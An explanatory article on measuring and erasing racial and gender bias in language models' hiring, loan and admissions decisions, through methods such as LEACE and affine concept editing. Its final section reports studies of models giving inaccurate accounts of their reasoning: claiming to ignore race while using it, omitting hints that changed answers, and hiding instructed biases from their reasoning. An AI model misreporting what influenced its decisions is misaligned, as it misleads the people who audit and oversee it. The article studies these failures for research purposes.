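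When Tripathy and Buckmann added a multiple of this difference to the middle layers, the model rejected almost all of the 32 white applicants they tested, all of whom it had originally approved. They conclude that training suppressed the racial signal without eliminating it. That is possible, but they had to multiply the difference by up to 40. The difference is normally about 1% as large as the activations, so at the highest multiple they were adding something about 40% as large. Differences between names from the same racial group had much less effect, but they were also smaller, so the same multiple changed the activations less. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method did not reliably change decisions.

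Training fewer than 6,000 of Gemma's 12 billion weights was also enough to make it discriminate by race. This shows how easily equal treatment can be undone, but a model might learn just as quickly to reject people whose names start with a vowel. Without testing an arbitrary rule like that for comparison, the speed of learning doesn't prove that the model already had a latent racial bias.

A model that represents race less isn't necessarily less biased either. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligned but Blind* that safety training increased bias in word association tests, and that the trained models represented race less in their early layers when the context was ambiguous. They suggest that when a model doesn't recognize "black" as a reference to race, it fails to apply what it learned about avoiding prejudice. If so, the models stayed biased because they missed the reference to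 race, rather than because they recognized it and hid its effect.

Testing a trained model in situations its training didn't cover would give better evidence. Suppose a bank trains a model to disregard gender in loan applications that state it. The bank could first vary the context, such as by moving the gender to the end of the file, adding a description of the bank's culture or asking for a written assessment. At each step, it would need to compare the model's decisions with those it makes when gender is removed from the same applications, because the model may have learned to avoid judging described people at all, as GPT-5.6 Luna often did with participants' reports.

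The next test is whether the trained model still responds to proxies for the feature. If it ignores the word "woman" but still marks down a women's college, it may be inferring gender from the college, or it may just have learned to rate that college poorly. Comparing the college's effect before and after training would help show which. If training on the word alone also weakened the college's effect, both effects probably relied on some of the same processing.

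Finally, researchers can switch off the attention heads that, before training, carried gender information to the decision. If the trained model no longer uses those heads for this, the gap should stay at zero. If a separate correction cancels their effect, switching them off leaves only the correction, and a model with *b* and *c* both at 0.4 would favour men by 0.4. The test would miss a correction that takes its own signal from the same heads, because switching them off would remove the correction too. Only a change of context could then reveal it.

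## Erasing the feature from the model's activations

Concept erasure edits a model's activations while it runs, so that later layers have less of the feature to use. Unlike fine-tuning a model to use the feature less, it leaves the weights unchanged. Anyone who runs an open model can do this, but customers of a commercial model usually can't, because the developer doesn't give them access to the activations.

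### Directions

A token's activations at one layer are a few thousand numbers, which define a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in this space is a list of weights, one for each number. Multiplying every number by its weight and adding the results gives the projection, which is the point's position along that direction. If the projection is usually higher for women than for men, a linear probe can predict gender by comparing the projection with a threshold.

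Let *v* be the activations and *u* a direction scaled to length 1. This formula removes everything that lies along *u*:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u*)*u*

For example, if *v* is (3, 5) and *u* is (1, 0), the projection is 3 and the result is (0, 5).

Bolukbasi and colleagues tried in 2016 to remove gender bias from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each represent one word. They found a gender direction from pairs such as "he" and "she" and removed it from words that should be neutral. Gonen and Goldberg showed in 2019 that such methods only hid the bias, because the altered embeddings still contained a lot of information about gender.

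### One probe after another

In response, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let a program find the directions. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to read the feature.
2. Remove the probe's direction from all the activations.
3. Train a new probe on the edited activations.
4. Repeat until no new probe does better than guessing.

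They tested it on the embeddings of thousands of words with strong male or female associations. A linear probe classified the words perfectly at first, but was right only 49.3% of the time after 35 rounds. A small neural network, which can combine the numbers in an embedding in more complicated ways, was still right 85% of the time.

INLP needs many rounds because a probe's direction is often not the one along which the groups' averages differ. Suppose the averages for women and men differ by 1 in each of two numbers, but the second number is much noisier. A probe might use only the first number. Removing its direction would leave the difference in the second number, so the next probe could use it. Removing the direction (1, 1), along which the averages differ, would make the averages equal in one step.

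*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) confirms this on word embeddings. A single projection along the difference between the averages hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed the relationships between other words less. Kumar and colleagues (2022) also showed that INLP needlessly damages useful information unrelated to the feature.

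The same weakness appears in language models. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an attempt to erase information about whether a statement is correct from five models' activations. After 32 rounds of INLP, probes still ranked a correct example above an incorrect one 58% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another method, which learns a single projection, reduced this to about 50% in all five models.

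### The smallest sufficient change

A theorem in *LEACE* (2023) explains why one step can be enough:

No linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if the average activations are the same for every value of the feature.

"Beat" here means achieve a lower average loss, for any loss that is convex in the probe's output. With such a loss, replacing several outputs with their average never increases the average loss. A linear probe's average output for a group equals its output at the group's average activations, so giving everyone in the group that output does at least as well as the probe's original outputs. If all groups have the same average activations, everyone gets the same output, so a constant guess does at least as well as the probe. But if the averages differ, a probe that uses the difference even slightly can do better than a constant guess.

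LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal with this formula:

*v*′ = *v* − *W*⁺*PW*(*v* − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the overall average. *W* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions and their numbers are uncorrelated, *P* keeps only the part that correlates with the feature, and *W*⁺ reverses the rescaling. For a feature with two values, the formula becomes

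*v*′ = *v* − *δ* × [*δ*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹(*v* − *μ*)] / [*δ*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹*δ*]

where *δ* is the difference between the two groups' averages and *Σ* is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together. (This version assumes that *Σ* has an inverse.) The fraction is a single number that is, on average, exactly 1 higher in one group than in the other. Subtracting *δ* that many times therefore removes the whole difference between the averages.

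Many other edits would also make the averages equal, including setting every activation to zero, which would destroy the model. Among the edits that make the averages equal by multiplying the activations by a matrix and adding a constant, LEACE has the smallest average squared distance between the old and new activations. This remains true even if changes in some directions are weighted more heavily than changes in others.

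To illustrate "least change", suppose a model's activations for equal numbers of women and men each consist of two numbers. The first averages 3 for women and 1 for men, and the second averages 5 for both. Within each group, the first number tends to be 0.8 higher for each increase of 1 in the second. A simple edit would set everyone's first number to the overall average of 2, which turns (3, 6) into (2, 6). LEACE turns it into (2.8, 6). The second number is 1 above average, which predicts a first number 0.8 above the group's average for both women and men, so LEACE keeps that 0.8.

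One test applied LEACE to BERT's activations for short biographies, from which a classifier predicted each person's profession. LEACE cut the typical difference between women and men in how often the classifier recognized their profession from 0.198 to 0.084. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But retraining the classifier on the edited activations raised the difference to 0.158. This reversed most of the reduction, even though no linear probe could predict gender from the edited activations across the dataset as a whole.

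Language models need more than one edit because they process the text again at every layer. *LEACE* describes "concept scrubbing", which edits every layer in order. Each edit changes what later layers receive, so the program has to edit the first layer before it calculates the averages for the second, and so on. Calculating all the edits from the unedited model could leave some of the feature behind.

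The researchers erased part-of-speech information from the activations of seven language models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, LEACE raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while an older method that ignores correlations between the numbers in the activations raised it to 3.24. Removing random directions had no effect. Both methods erase part-of-speech information equally well by the theorem's standard, so the extra damage from the older method must come from losing other information.

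### Moving everyone to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks used a related method, affine concept editing, on the hiring decisions in which anti-bias instructions had left large gaps. They took Tamkin and colleagues' artificial prompts, which cover many kinds of decision, and did the following at each layer:

1. They averaged the activations over all tokens, separately for the two groups, such as Black and white people.
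2. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number in the result by its standard deviation, so that numbers with large natural variation would not dominate. Scaled to length 1, this gave the direction *u*.
3. They calculated *b*, the midpoint between the two groups' average projections on *u*.
4. While the model read a résumé, they moved every token's projection to this midpoint.

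For one feature, the edit is

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

If the direction is (1, 0) and the two groups' average projections are 3 and 1, the midpoint is 2, so the edit changes an activation of (3, 5) to (2, 5). Removing the direction entirely would give (0, 5), which is further from both groups than an ordinary activation is. In early experiments, this cruder edit worked on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suspect the cause is the Gemma-3 models' unusually large activations.

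The edit gives all activations the same projection on *u*, but the groups' averages can still differ in other directions because dividing by the standard deviations tilts *u* away from the line between the two averages. The LEACE theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that this method works, so the method has to be judged by its effect on the model's decisions.

That evidence is good. When the prompt included company details, the edit shrank gaps of up to about 12 percentage points to less than 2.5 points in all four open models, and typically to less than 1. It also worked with a different company and with a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The directions came from short artificial scenarios but still worked on real résumés several times as long.

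The college experiment was a harder test of transfer because the only hint of race was an alumni network, a kind of signal absent from the artificial prompts. Erasing the same directions still reduced gaps of up to 7.6 points, mostly to below 2.5.

This drop also suggests that the models inferred race from the college and used it. If they had preferred Howard to Georgetown only for academic reasons, editing a racial direction should have made little difference. However, the direction may also capture other differences between the two groups in the artificial prompts.

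The edit cost little general ability in three of the four models. The table shows their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects:

| Model | Before the edit | After the edit | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | −0.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | −1.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | −3.7 |

In hiring prompts where the models had shown little bias, erasing the feature changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 percentage points. These models still accepted some candidates and rejected others, unlike the small models that responded to an instruction by admitting everyone or no one.

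The anti-bias instructions stayed in the prompts throughout, so the experiment measured the combined effect of the edit and the instructions. The edit removed most of the gap that the instructions had left. The experiment doesn't show whether the edit would work as well without the instructions, but that would be easy to test.

### Searching for the part that changes the decision

Nguyen and Tan looked for race differently. They asked which part of the activations would change the decision in the same way as changing the applicant's name. Their method, distributed alignment search, works with pairs of applicants. Suppose Connor and Lakesha have applied to a university with different grades:

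1. Run Connor's application with Lakesha's name in place of his, and record the decision. This is the target.
2. Run both original applications and save their activations at one layer and token.
3. Choose a candidate subspace, which is a set of directions. Replace the part of Connor's activations that lies in this subspace with the same part of Lakesha's, and let the model finish.
4. Compare the decision with the target, adjust the subspace to make a match more likely, and repeat with many other pairs.

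If *P* keeps the part of the activations inside the subspace, the exchange in step 3 is

new activations = Connor's − *P*(Connor's) + *P*(Lakesha's)

When the search succeeds, the exchange transfers the effect of the name but leaves Connor's grades in place. In Gemma 2B, the exchange worked best at the last token, where it produced the target decision 85% of the time for university admissions and 84% for hiring. In LLaMA 3.2 3B, the best result was 72%. The subspace that worked best for reducing bias had 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, while Karvonen and Marks used a single direction for race.

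Nguyen and Tan then tried two edits. One replaced each applicant's part of the subspace with the average over applicants of all races, and the other deleted that part. As a control, they also deleted 500 random dimensions. The table shows the results for Gemma, using the bias score from their test of instructions, where 0 means that the name never changed a decision:

| Edit | Admissions: bias score | Admitted | Hiring: bias score | Hired |
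|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 55% | 8.6 | 64% |
| Average the race subspace | 5.8 | 60% | 5.3 | 67% |
| Delete the race subspace | 2.6 | 63% | 0.0 | 0% |
| Delete 500 random dimensions | 0.0 | 0% | 0.0 | 0% |

In Gemma, averaging reduced the bias score by 57% for admissions and 38% for hiring and left the model usable. Deletion reduced the bias more for admissions, but it made the model reject every job candidate. In LLaMA, averaging reduced the bias in admissions by 32%, but the researchers could not reduce it in hiring.

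Averaging also overcorrected in admissions. Gemma originally admitted 62% of applicants with white names and 50% of those with Black names. After averaging, it admitted 58% and 63%, respectively. One possible reason is that the subspace contained most of race's influence on the decision (*b* in the earlier notation) but not all of the model's own correction for it (*c*). Removing *b* but leaving some of *c* would reverse the gap. Another possibility is that averaging a quarter of all dimensions also blurred information about the applicants' qualifications.

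### Why only one of the edits transferred

To see whether the race subspace would work elsewhere, Nguyen and Tan took the one they had found for admissions and averaged it in three new situations:

| New situation | Bias score before | Bias score after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring instead of admissions | 7.3 | 2.7 | 66% | 70% |
| Same facts as a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | 41% | 4% |
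| Race stated in the profile | 22.3 | 4.8 | 54% | 74% |

The race subspace transferred from students to job candidates. Changing the layout did more harm than the switch to hiring, because Gemma rejected almost everybody when the application became a bulleted list. When the race was stated, the bias score fell a long way. But averaging all of the activations, including the parts outside the subspace, reduced the score just as much and changed the acceptance rate less, so we can learn little about the race subspace from that drop.

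Karvonen and Marks's directions, in contrast, transferred from artificial scenarios to real résumés and from names to colleges. Much of this is probably due to how the two teams found their edits. Karvonen and Marks averaged over many scenarios and all tokens, which tends to cancel whatever is peculiar to one prompt, so the difference between two groups' averages mostly reflects the groups. Nguyen and Tan used distributed alignment search, which keeps anything that helps to reproduce the decision in the training prompts. They trained it on a single template, with 500 dimensions to adjust, at the last token before the model's answer. Those dimensions may hold quite different information when the prompt's layout changes.

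The location of the edit also matters. Nguyen and Tan edited only the last token, at one layer. The name remained intact earlier in the prompt, so attention heads in later layers could carry its influence back to the last token. Karvonen and Marks edited every token at every layer, which leaves fewer ways for the influence to return.

But the studies also used models of different sizes. Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B are much smaller than the models Karvonen and Marks edited, which have 12 to 27 billion parameters, and a larger model may represent race more consistently. The direct test would be to apply the difference between averages to Gemma 2B's bulleted lists. If it worked there, the difference in method would explain the failure better than the difference in model size.

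### A signal that averages miss

Equal averages stop linear probes from detecting a feature, but a language model's layers are not linear. Suppose one number in the activations is +1 for half of the women, −1 for the other half, and 0 for all men. Both groups average 0, so LEACE has nothing to remove. Squaring the number still reveals gender, because the square is 1 for women and 0 for men. A feed-forward network can learn to compute something similar.

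A stricter method makes the whole distributions match. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, search for a projection after which the two groups' activations are spread out in the same way. They measure the remaining difference with

*D* = average similarity within group A + average similarity within group B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

where the similarity of two points *x* and *y* is exp(−(*x* − *y*)²/2σ²), and σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. *D* is zero only if the distributions are identical. In the example with +1, −1 and 0, and with σ equal to 1, the average similarity is 0.57 among women, 1 among men and 0.61 between women and men. *D* is therefore 0.57 + 1 − 1.22, or 0.35, even though the averages are the same.

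This protection can make the activations less useful for other tasks. A neural network could originally identify gender from BERT's activations for biographies 99.4% of the time. After Saillenfest and Lemberger applied a version of LEACE and then reduced the activations to 50 dimensions with their own method, accuracy fell to 54.1%, compared with 53.5% for guessing. But accuracy at identifying the profession also fell, from about 80% to 54%. Keeping 150 dimensions gave a better compromise, with 55.9% accuracy for gender and 65.5% for profession.

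Newer methods seem to lose less. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) tested erasing three features (gender, agreement with the user, and whether a reply is safe) from the middle layers of 13 language models. After LEACE, a newly trained neural network could still predict the erased feature about 19 percentage points better than guessing, on average. *Shielded Representations* (2023) had adapted INLP to use neural networks instead of linear probes, which reduced the figure to about 10 points.

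Avitan and colleagues' own method also trains a neural network to find the feature, then adjusts each activation to make the feature harder to read. It moves activations only in directions in which similar, unedited activations vary. This is meant to keep the edited activations realistic, much as the midpoint does in affine concept editing. The method regularly retrains the network to find any remaining trace of the feature.

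The best version of the method removed nearly all the readable signal in 37 of the 39 combinations of model and feature, while lowering accuracy on a related property it was supposed to preserve by at most 3 points. Gender was the hardest feature to remove because it is closely tied to profession. When the allowed loss of accuracy on the related property was 1 point, the method reduced predictions of gender to chance in only 3 of the 13 models, but when the allowed loss was 5 points, it did so in 12.

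Avitan and colleagues tested what a probe could detect, but not how the models' decisions changed. Their standard also depends on the probe, a network with one or two small layers that might miss a more complicated signal. *LEACE* conjectures that no edit can protect against every possible nonlinear probe without doing damage, since activations could in principle hold a feature in something like encrypted form.

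A probe can also read a feature that has little influence on the model's decisions. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) discusses edits that shrink a direction without removing it. If an edit multiplies the gender number by 0.1, a new probe can learn a weight 10 times larger and read gender as well as before. The model's later layers can't compensate in this way because their weights are fixed. In the earlier two-number example, the gap between women and men would fall from 0.8 to 0.08, so the edit would remove 90% of gender's influence even though the probe's results would suggest it had failed completely.

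### When the feature goes with merit

Erasure can even create a group gap. Suppose 80% of the applicants in group A are qualified and 40% in group B, and the activations contain a number that is 1 for qualified applicants and 0 for the others. It averages 0.8 in group A and 0.4 in group B, so a linear probe can use it to guess the group. An eraser can make the averages equal either by deleting the information about qualifications or by shifting the number by 0.4 in favour of group B. The shift gives equally qualified applicants from different groups different activations.

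He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is general. Let *π*ₐ and *π*ᵦ be the shares of qualified people in the two groups, and suppose that being qualified raises a linear score by *d* in both. Equal average scores require

score of A − score of B, at equal qualifications = −(*π*ₐ − *π*ᵦ) × *d*

In the example, this is −(0.8 − 0.4) × 1, or −0.4. The right-hand side is zero only if the groups are equally qualified or the score no longer distinguishes qualified from unqualified people. Even if more powerful erasure leaves nothing about the group readable from the activations overall, the group must still be readable among equally qualified people, unless the activations have lost all information about qualifications.

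This may explain why bias returned when the LEACE researchers retrained their classifier of professions. Women and men are unevenly distributed across professions, so making their overall averages equal can leave a difference between female and male nurses, which a new classifier can use. Saillenfest and Lemberger similarly found that with 50 dimensions, gender was almost unreadable, but the difference between women and men in how often a classifier recognized their profession was still 0.082, about half the original 0.156.

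He and colleagues propose fitting a single edit that makes the averages equal among qualified people and, separately, among unqualified people. Applying it doesn't require knowing who is qualified. They tested the edit on the activations of image models, where it recovered most of the accuracy lost with LEACE on chest X-rays. Ravfogel and colleagues had used a similar idea in 2020, training each probe on people from a single profession.

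Karvonen and Marks largely avoided this problem through their choice of data. Their artificial prompts describe the same situations for every group, so race and gender were unrelated to merit in the data they used to calculate the directions. If an employer instead used its own past applicants, and the Black applicants had less experience on average, the "race" direction would partly represent experience.

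Even with balanced data, the model may combine a feature with something relevant to the decision. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identifies a direction for perceived expertise, shows that moving the activations along it changes how often language models hire candidates, and compares candidates' positions on it by race and gender. If a name raises a candidate's perceived expertise, the name influences the decision through a direction that an employer wants the model to use. Deleting that direction would remove the bias, but also much of what the employer wants the model to learn from the résumé.

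Editing only the race direction avoids this loss, but proxies for race can still influence the decision. The word "Morehouse" may activate features for a Black college, a men's college, Atlanta and certain famous graduates. Editing the race direction removes at most the first. If a later layer has learned to favour one of the others, it can reproduce part of the gap without representing race. The small gaps that remained in the college experiment could come from such proxies or from real differences between the colleges.

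### The midpoint and the blinded decision

Even when affine concept editing closes the gap between groups, moving everyone to the midpoint may not produce the decision the model would make without knowing the applicant's gender. Suppose women average 3 and men average 1 along the gender direction in the model's activations, so the edit moves everyone to 2. If the model treats an applicant of unspecified gender much like a man, that applicant might be at 1.2 instead.

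The decision at the midpoint may not lie halfway between the decisions for the two groups. Tripathy and Buckmann used large edits to reverse Gemma 3 12B's approvals of white mortgage applicants, but the same edits in the opposite direction had much less effect on approved Black applicants. Qwen2.5 showed the opposite pattern. Smaller edits near the midpoint could have more even effects, but given these results, we shouldn't assume that a model responds equally in both directions.

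Acceptance rates can stay stable even when individual decisions change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Karvonen and Marks compared rates and gaps, and Nguyen and Tan compared rates and bias scores, so neither study measured how far each decision was from the blinded decision.

Measuring the distance would take three runs on the same résumés: the edited model with names, the unedited model without names, and the edited model without names. The distance is the difference between the first two. Comparing the last two shows how much the edit changes decisions when there is no name to erase, and so how much of the distance may come from damage to other information. A researcher could also replace the midpoint with the average projection of the nameless résumés. That would move applicants to where the model places people whose race and gender it hasn't been told, which is closer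 to what an employer asks for when it tells a model to ignore those traits.

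## What a model's claim to have ignored something shows

Asking a model whether it used an applicant's gender is easier than running the same application several times. Many models also say without being asked, in their reasoning or in their justification for a decision, that they ignored a feature. This section calls such claims stated compliance, and they can be wrong. In Arnold and colleagues' urn game, for example, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote that it did not adjust for race and then discarded a Black professor's report.

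### One answer and a disposition

Whether a model's claim "I ignored gender" is true of one decision depends on what the model would have decided about the same applicant with a different gender. A bank also needs to know whether the model has a disposition to ignore gender, which is a pattern of decisions across counterfactual pairs and across all the contexts in which the bank will use the model. Similarly, a vase is fragile because it would break if somebody dropped it, even if it stands on a shelf for years.

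A single compliant answer is consistent with almost any tendency to use the feature. If gender changes 10% of a model's decisions, two inputs that differ only in gender will get the same decision 90% of the time, and an auditor needs 29 such pairs for a 95% chance of finding at least one that disagrees. Even a thousand agreeing pairs are evidence only about the prompt the auditor used, and adding a paragraph about the company's culture can bring the gender gap back.

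A model's statement that it ignored a feature is weaker evidence than a compliant answer because the statement isn't a decision about an applicant. The model produces it like any other text, and "I considered only the qualifications" is a likely sentence in any assessment meant to look fair. The statement can affect the decision only if it comes first, and even then the model's reasoning may leave out other things that affected the decision.

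Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what produced the decision, though they differ on how closely it must match. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires a faithful explanation to identify all the causally important factors and how they relate to one another. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models consistent with themselves, describes a test that is easier to run, in which researchers change the factors cited as decisive in the reasoning and see whether the decision changes as the reasoning implies.

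When a model claims to have ignored gender but didn't, at least three things could have happened:

- Gender influenced the decision, and the model has no way of telling. An early layer made "yes" more likely, and nothing that later layers can put into words records why.
- Gender influenced the decision, and the model could have reported this, but its account leaves it out.
- The model had the unbiased answer and gave a different one, as Christian and Mazor's models sometimes did after reading the verdict of their blinded copy.

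A model can give the same assurance in all three situations. The remedies differ because training a model to report more openly can help only if it has something to report.

### Reasoning that never mentions race

Karvonen and Marks looked for signs of racial or gender influence in the justifications that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o wrote about job applicants. They took the conditions in which the models had favoured Black or female candidates, searched the justifications for keywords, and had GPT-4o review them too. No justification mentioned race or gender.

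They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In one setting, it chose Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Changing the name reversed the decision for 63 résumés, and they again found no acknowledgement of race or gender in the reasoning. With none in 63, the true rate of acknowledgement is probably below 5%. The prompts told the models not to discriminate, so anyone who read the reasoning would have concluded that the models had complied.

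A larger study found that silence is common but not universal. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. A language model proposed features that might matter, and other models wrote two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without. The researchers counted a feature as an unverbalized bias if it met two conditions:

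1. It shifted decisions significantly in one direction.
2. The models cited it in no more than 30% of the cases in which the decision flipped.

When loan applications included a sentence about the applicant's religion, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair, it called a debt-to-income ratio insurmountable for one version of the applicant and said good credit outweighed the same ratio for the other. Each explanation looks reasonable alone, so the inconsistency is visible only when the two are compared.

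Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic features much more often than GPT-4.1. It brought up one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, it sometimes added that such details were "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The method can't show whether this claim of compliance was true. Arcuschin and colleagues count even a dismissal as a mention, so a model that often falsely denied using race would pass their filter.

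The study also shows that a model can leave out an influence even when it has the information to report it. The researchers' prompts told Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour certain features and to keep this out of its reasoning, so the model had been given the cause. Their method detected 34 of the 40 secret biases, which means that the decisions shifted and the reasoning mostly omitted the cause. This result doesn't show that models do this without being told to.

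### Concealment or many small nudges

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, disputes that such omissions amount to deception. (A "chain of thought" is the reasoning a model writes before it answers.) Training rewards models for correct answers, so their reasoning tends to contain whatever helps them reach one, and mentioning an influence rarely helps. According to the post, the hidden information makes some remarks slightly more likely at every step. If it raises the chance of a remark from 5% to 10% at each of ten independent opportunities, the chance that the remark appears at least once rises from 40% to 65%.

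Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested this with multiple-choice questions and a small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1:

1. They added a hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and picked a response that chose the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint.
2. They cut the reasoning off after a certain sentence and pasted the first part into a prompt without the hint.
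3. They had the model continue 100 times and counted how often it chose the hinted answer.

Across 40 questions, the hinted answer generally became more common as more sentences were pasted in, usually without a sudden jump. The hint had therefore influenced the reasoning throughout. The word "wait", which often precedes a correction, appeared 30% less often in reasoning written with a hint.

They also applied the idea to résumés, using Qwen3-8B and eight prompts on which its decisions varied. Some remarks, such as calling the candidate too senior, made an interview less likely. The model made different remarks about Black women and white men with the same résumé, and the differences tended to match the direction of the bias, though the correlation was only 0.25. On average, the choice of remarks accounted for 77.5% of the effect of race and gender on the decision.

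That figure comes from a regression, and it would look much the same if an early leaning towards "no" had produced both the remark and the rejection. The researchers got better evidence that the remarks matter by restarting the reasoning before and after each kind of remark and comparing the decisions. The analysis was significant for only five of the eight résumés, and it covers one small model. Still, it offers an explanation for Karvonen and Marks's result that doesn't require concealment. The reasoning may be a real part of how the model decides, and race may affect which true things the model mentions.

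Karvonen and Marks suggest that a model can judge a résumé without reasoning and then write a plausible justification. A commenter on the LessWrong post raised a similar objection, citing earlier work in which cutting the reasoning short often left the answer unchanged. The reply was that checking a first guess can be useful even if it rarely changes the answer. The same model could do both, with reasoning contributing more when the problem is hard.

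Another post, *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, argues that an account of every influence might be impossibly long, and that people leave things out of their explanations too. This is a fair objection to requiring an explanation to list every cause. It is weaker when a bank asks about one named feature, because the answer can be as short as "yes, her gender raised the score."

Whether the omission is deceptive matters for how far to trust the model in general, but the bank's assurance is wrong either way. The nudging account suggests comparing many explanations from counterfactual pairs, which can reveal that the model calls one group "too senior" more often than another. Reading one explanation closely is unlikely to help, and the first post reports that even leading models of the time often agreed with reasoning that a hint had distorted.

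Reasoning text can be more reliable when anyone can check the result against it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined models that had to stay faithful to a source. In 65.1% of a Claude Sonnet model's reasoning texts, there was an argument that the source was misinformation, and the model then departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without comment. But when the reasoning text included an explicit aim to follow the source, the output almost always did so. Following a source is easier than ignoring gender, since the model can compare its output with the source as it writes.

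### How often models admit to a hint

Researchers can measure admissions on a larger scale by using hints, because they know what they added. The best-known figures come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues. According to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When reinforcement learning had taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

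Young then tested 12 open models, including several from late 2025 and early 2026, with the same six kinds of hint. He asked each of 498 questions with and without a hint and kept the 10,276 cases in which the model switched to the hinted wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. A separate keyword search looked for any mention of it, first in the reasoning and then in the final answer. The table shows five of the models:

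| Model | Acknowledged, according to the judge | Keywords in the reasoning | Keywords in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |
| **All 12 models** | **69.7%** | **87.5%** | **28.6%** |

These rates are much higher than the earlier ones, but they don't prove that models have become more open. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in the earlier study and 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. His two ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. He also ran each prompt only once, so some of the switches may have been due to chance.

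The difference between reasoning and final answers matters more for a bank, which may keep only the final answer. GPT-OSS-120B usually mentioned the hint in its reasoning but never in its answer. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation may be that a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning, including the hint. Either way, the lack of an acknowledgement in the final answer is weak evidence about what influenced it.

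How often models acknowledge a hint also depends on the kind of hint. They acknowledged a claim of unauthorized access to the answer key in 79.4% of cases, an expert's opinion in 53.9%, and a reminder of their own supposed earlier answer in 35.5%. The features that people ask models to ignore are more like an expert's opinion than a leaked answer key. An applicant's name is subtler still, because it doesn't point to an answer, and developers discourage models from writing that they prefer one race. That may be why the rate for résumés was zero.

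Contradictions also occur when the prompt contains no hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Sometimes a model answered "yes" to both and gave a coherent argument each time.

### Asking what would change the decision

A question such as "Would you have decided differently if the applicant were a man?" is more useful than "Did you ignore gender?" because its answer is a prediction that anyone can check. Models are not naturally good at such predictions, but some kinds of training help.

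In *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025), models had to predict a property of their own answer to a prompt, such as its second character or whether it would favour short-term gain. Before training, they did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. Training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of task from 32.6% to 49.4%. The researchers also trained other models on the same examples. Each model predicted itself better than the others predicted it, which suggests that it used information the examples didn't contain. The advantage was limited to simple tasks. Models could not predict properties of long outputs such as stories, and the training did not improve their performance on related tests of self-knowledge.

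Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked models without special training for counterfactual explanations. For instance, a model that had judged a patient at high risk of heart disease had to describe a similar patient whom it would judge at low risk. The researchers then gave the model the new case in a separate conversation, so that the original decision couldn't influence the answer. When asked for any change that would reverse the decision, the models usually proposed one that worked but was far larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest such change, they mostly proposed one too small to work. Their answers were therefore a poor guide to how strongly each detail affected their decisions.

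More favourable evidence comes from *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on choices made by 100 imaginary customers, such as a flat buyer who cares about ceiling height and natural light. Each customer gave five attributes random weights between −100 and 100, which the training data never stated. The researchers estimated the weights that the models had learned from their later choices, and asked the models in separate conversations to report them. They then trained the models to report weights correctly for some customers and tested them on others. The table shows the correlation between reported and actual weights:

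| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses by the original models | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Learned preferences, before practice in reporting | 0.54 | 0.50 |
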